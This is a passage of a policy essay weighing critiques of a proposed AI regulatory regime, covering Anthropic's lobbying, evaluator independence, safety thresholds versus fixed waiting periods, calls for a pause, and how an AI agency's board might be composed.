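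A company's lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its essays are. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion*, Politico obtained a confidential Anthropic draft in October that would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. An Anthropic spokesperson defended it as containing "sensible policies". Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, objected that this was the only federal bill the company had supported and that it did not do what Amodei's essay recommends. He suggests writing the strong bill Amodei describes and asking Anthropic to support or oppose it in public. Anthropic's answer would show what it wants better than more argument about Amodei's motives would.

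Le Pogam also complains that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could switch it off. That is a fair criticism of a plan that lets an agency block models and extend waits. A law can require the agency to publish its reasons, let developers appeal to a court, and make the agency's powers expire unless Congress renews them. Appeals would have to be quick, because during a long one a company might lose its market or continue training a dangerous model.

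Karpf worries instead that evaluators will have too little power. He expects an evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's engineers at the next desk to eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to that of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed in 2001. Government backing, a ban on evaluators joining companies they have recently assessed, and better pay would all help.

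Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can reliably determine how dangerous a model may become, so approving models one at a time would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement. Better officials would not solve this problem. The argument is a strong objection to safety thresholds but a weaker one to a fixed wait, which doesn't require anyone to measure the danger.

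Others think Amodei's plan is too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, says it would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026) reports that Representative Ro Khanna had already called in September for a ban on self-improving AI and for criminal penalties. Amodei replies that a full pause is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he believes it can be safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

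Yoon is right that 60 to 90 days could be too short, since no one has shown that safety researchers can learn what they need in that time. The agency's power to extend the wait may therefore matter more than the wait's initial length. The agency would need to say beforehand which findings would justify an extension, or developers would treat 90 days as the maximum.

Even perfect measurements would not settle how much risk people should accept for faster medical progress, or how many jobs they are willing to lose. OpenAI accepts that society must decide how far AI may exceed people. Developers can supply evidence for that decision, but nobody elected them to make it. In a democracy, that authority belongs to the legislature, which can set the goals and let an agency adjust the thresholds.

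Sanders and Casar would give their new department an advisory board of AI experts, who may know little about running a hospital or losing a job. The ozone treaty's fund split its seats equally between countries that needed help and countries that paid. An AI agency could similarly reserve seats for customers and unions, and let developers testify without giving them a vote.
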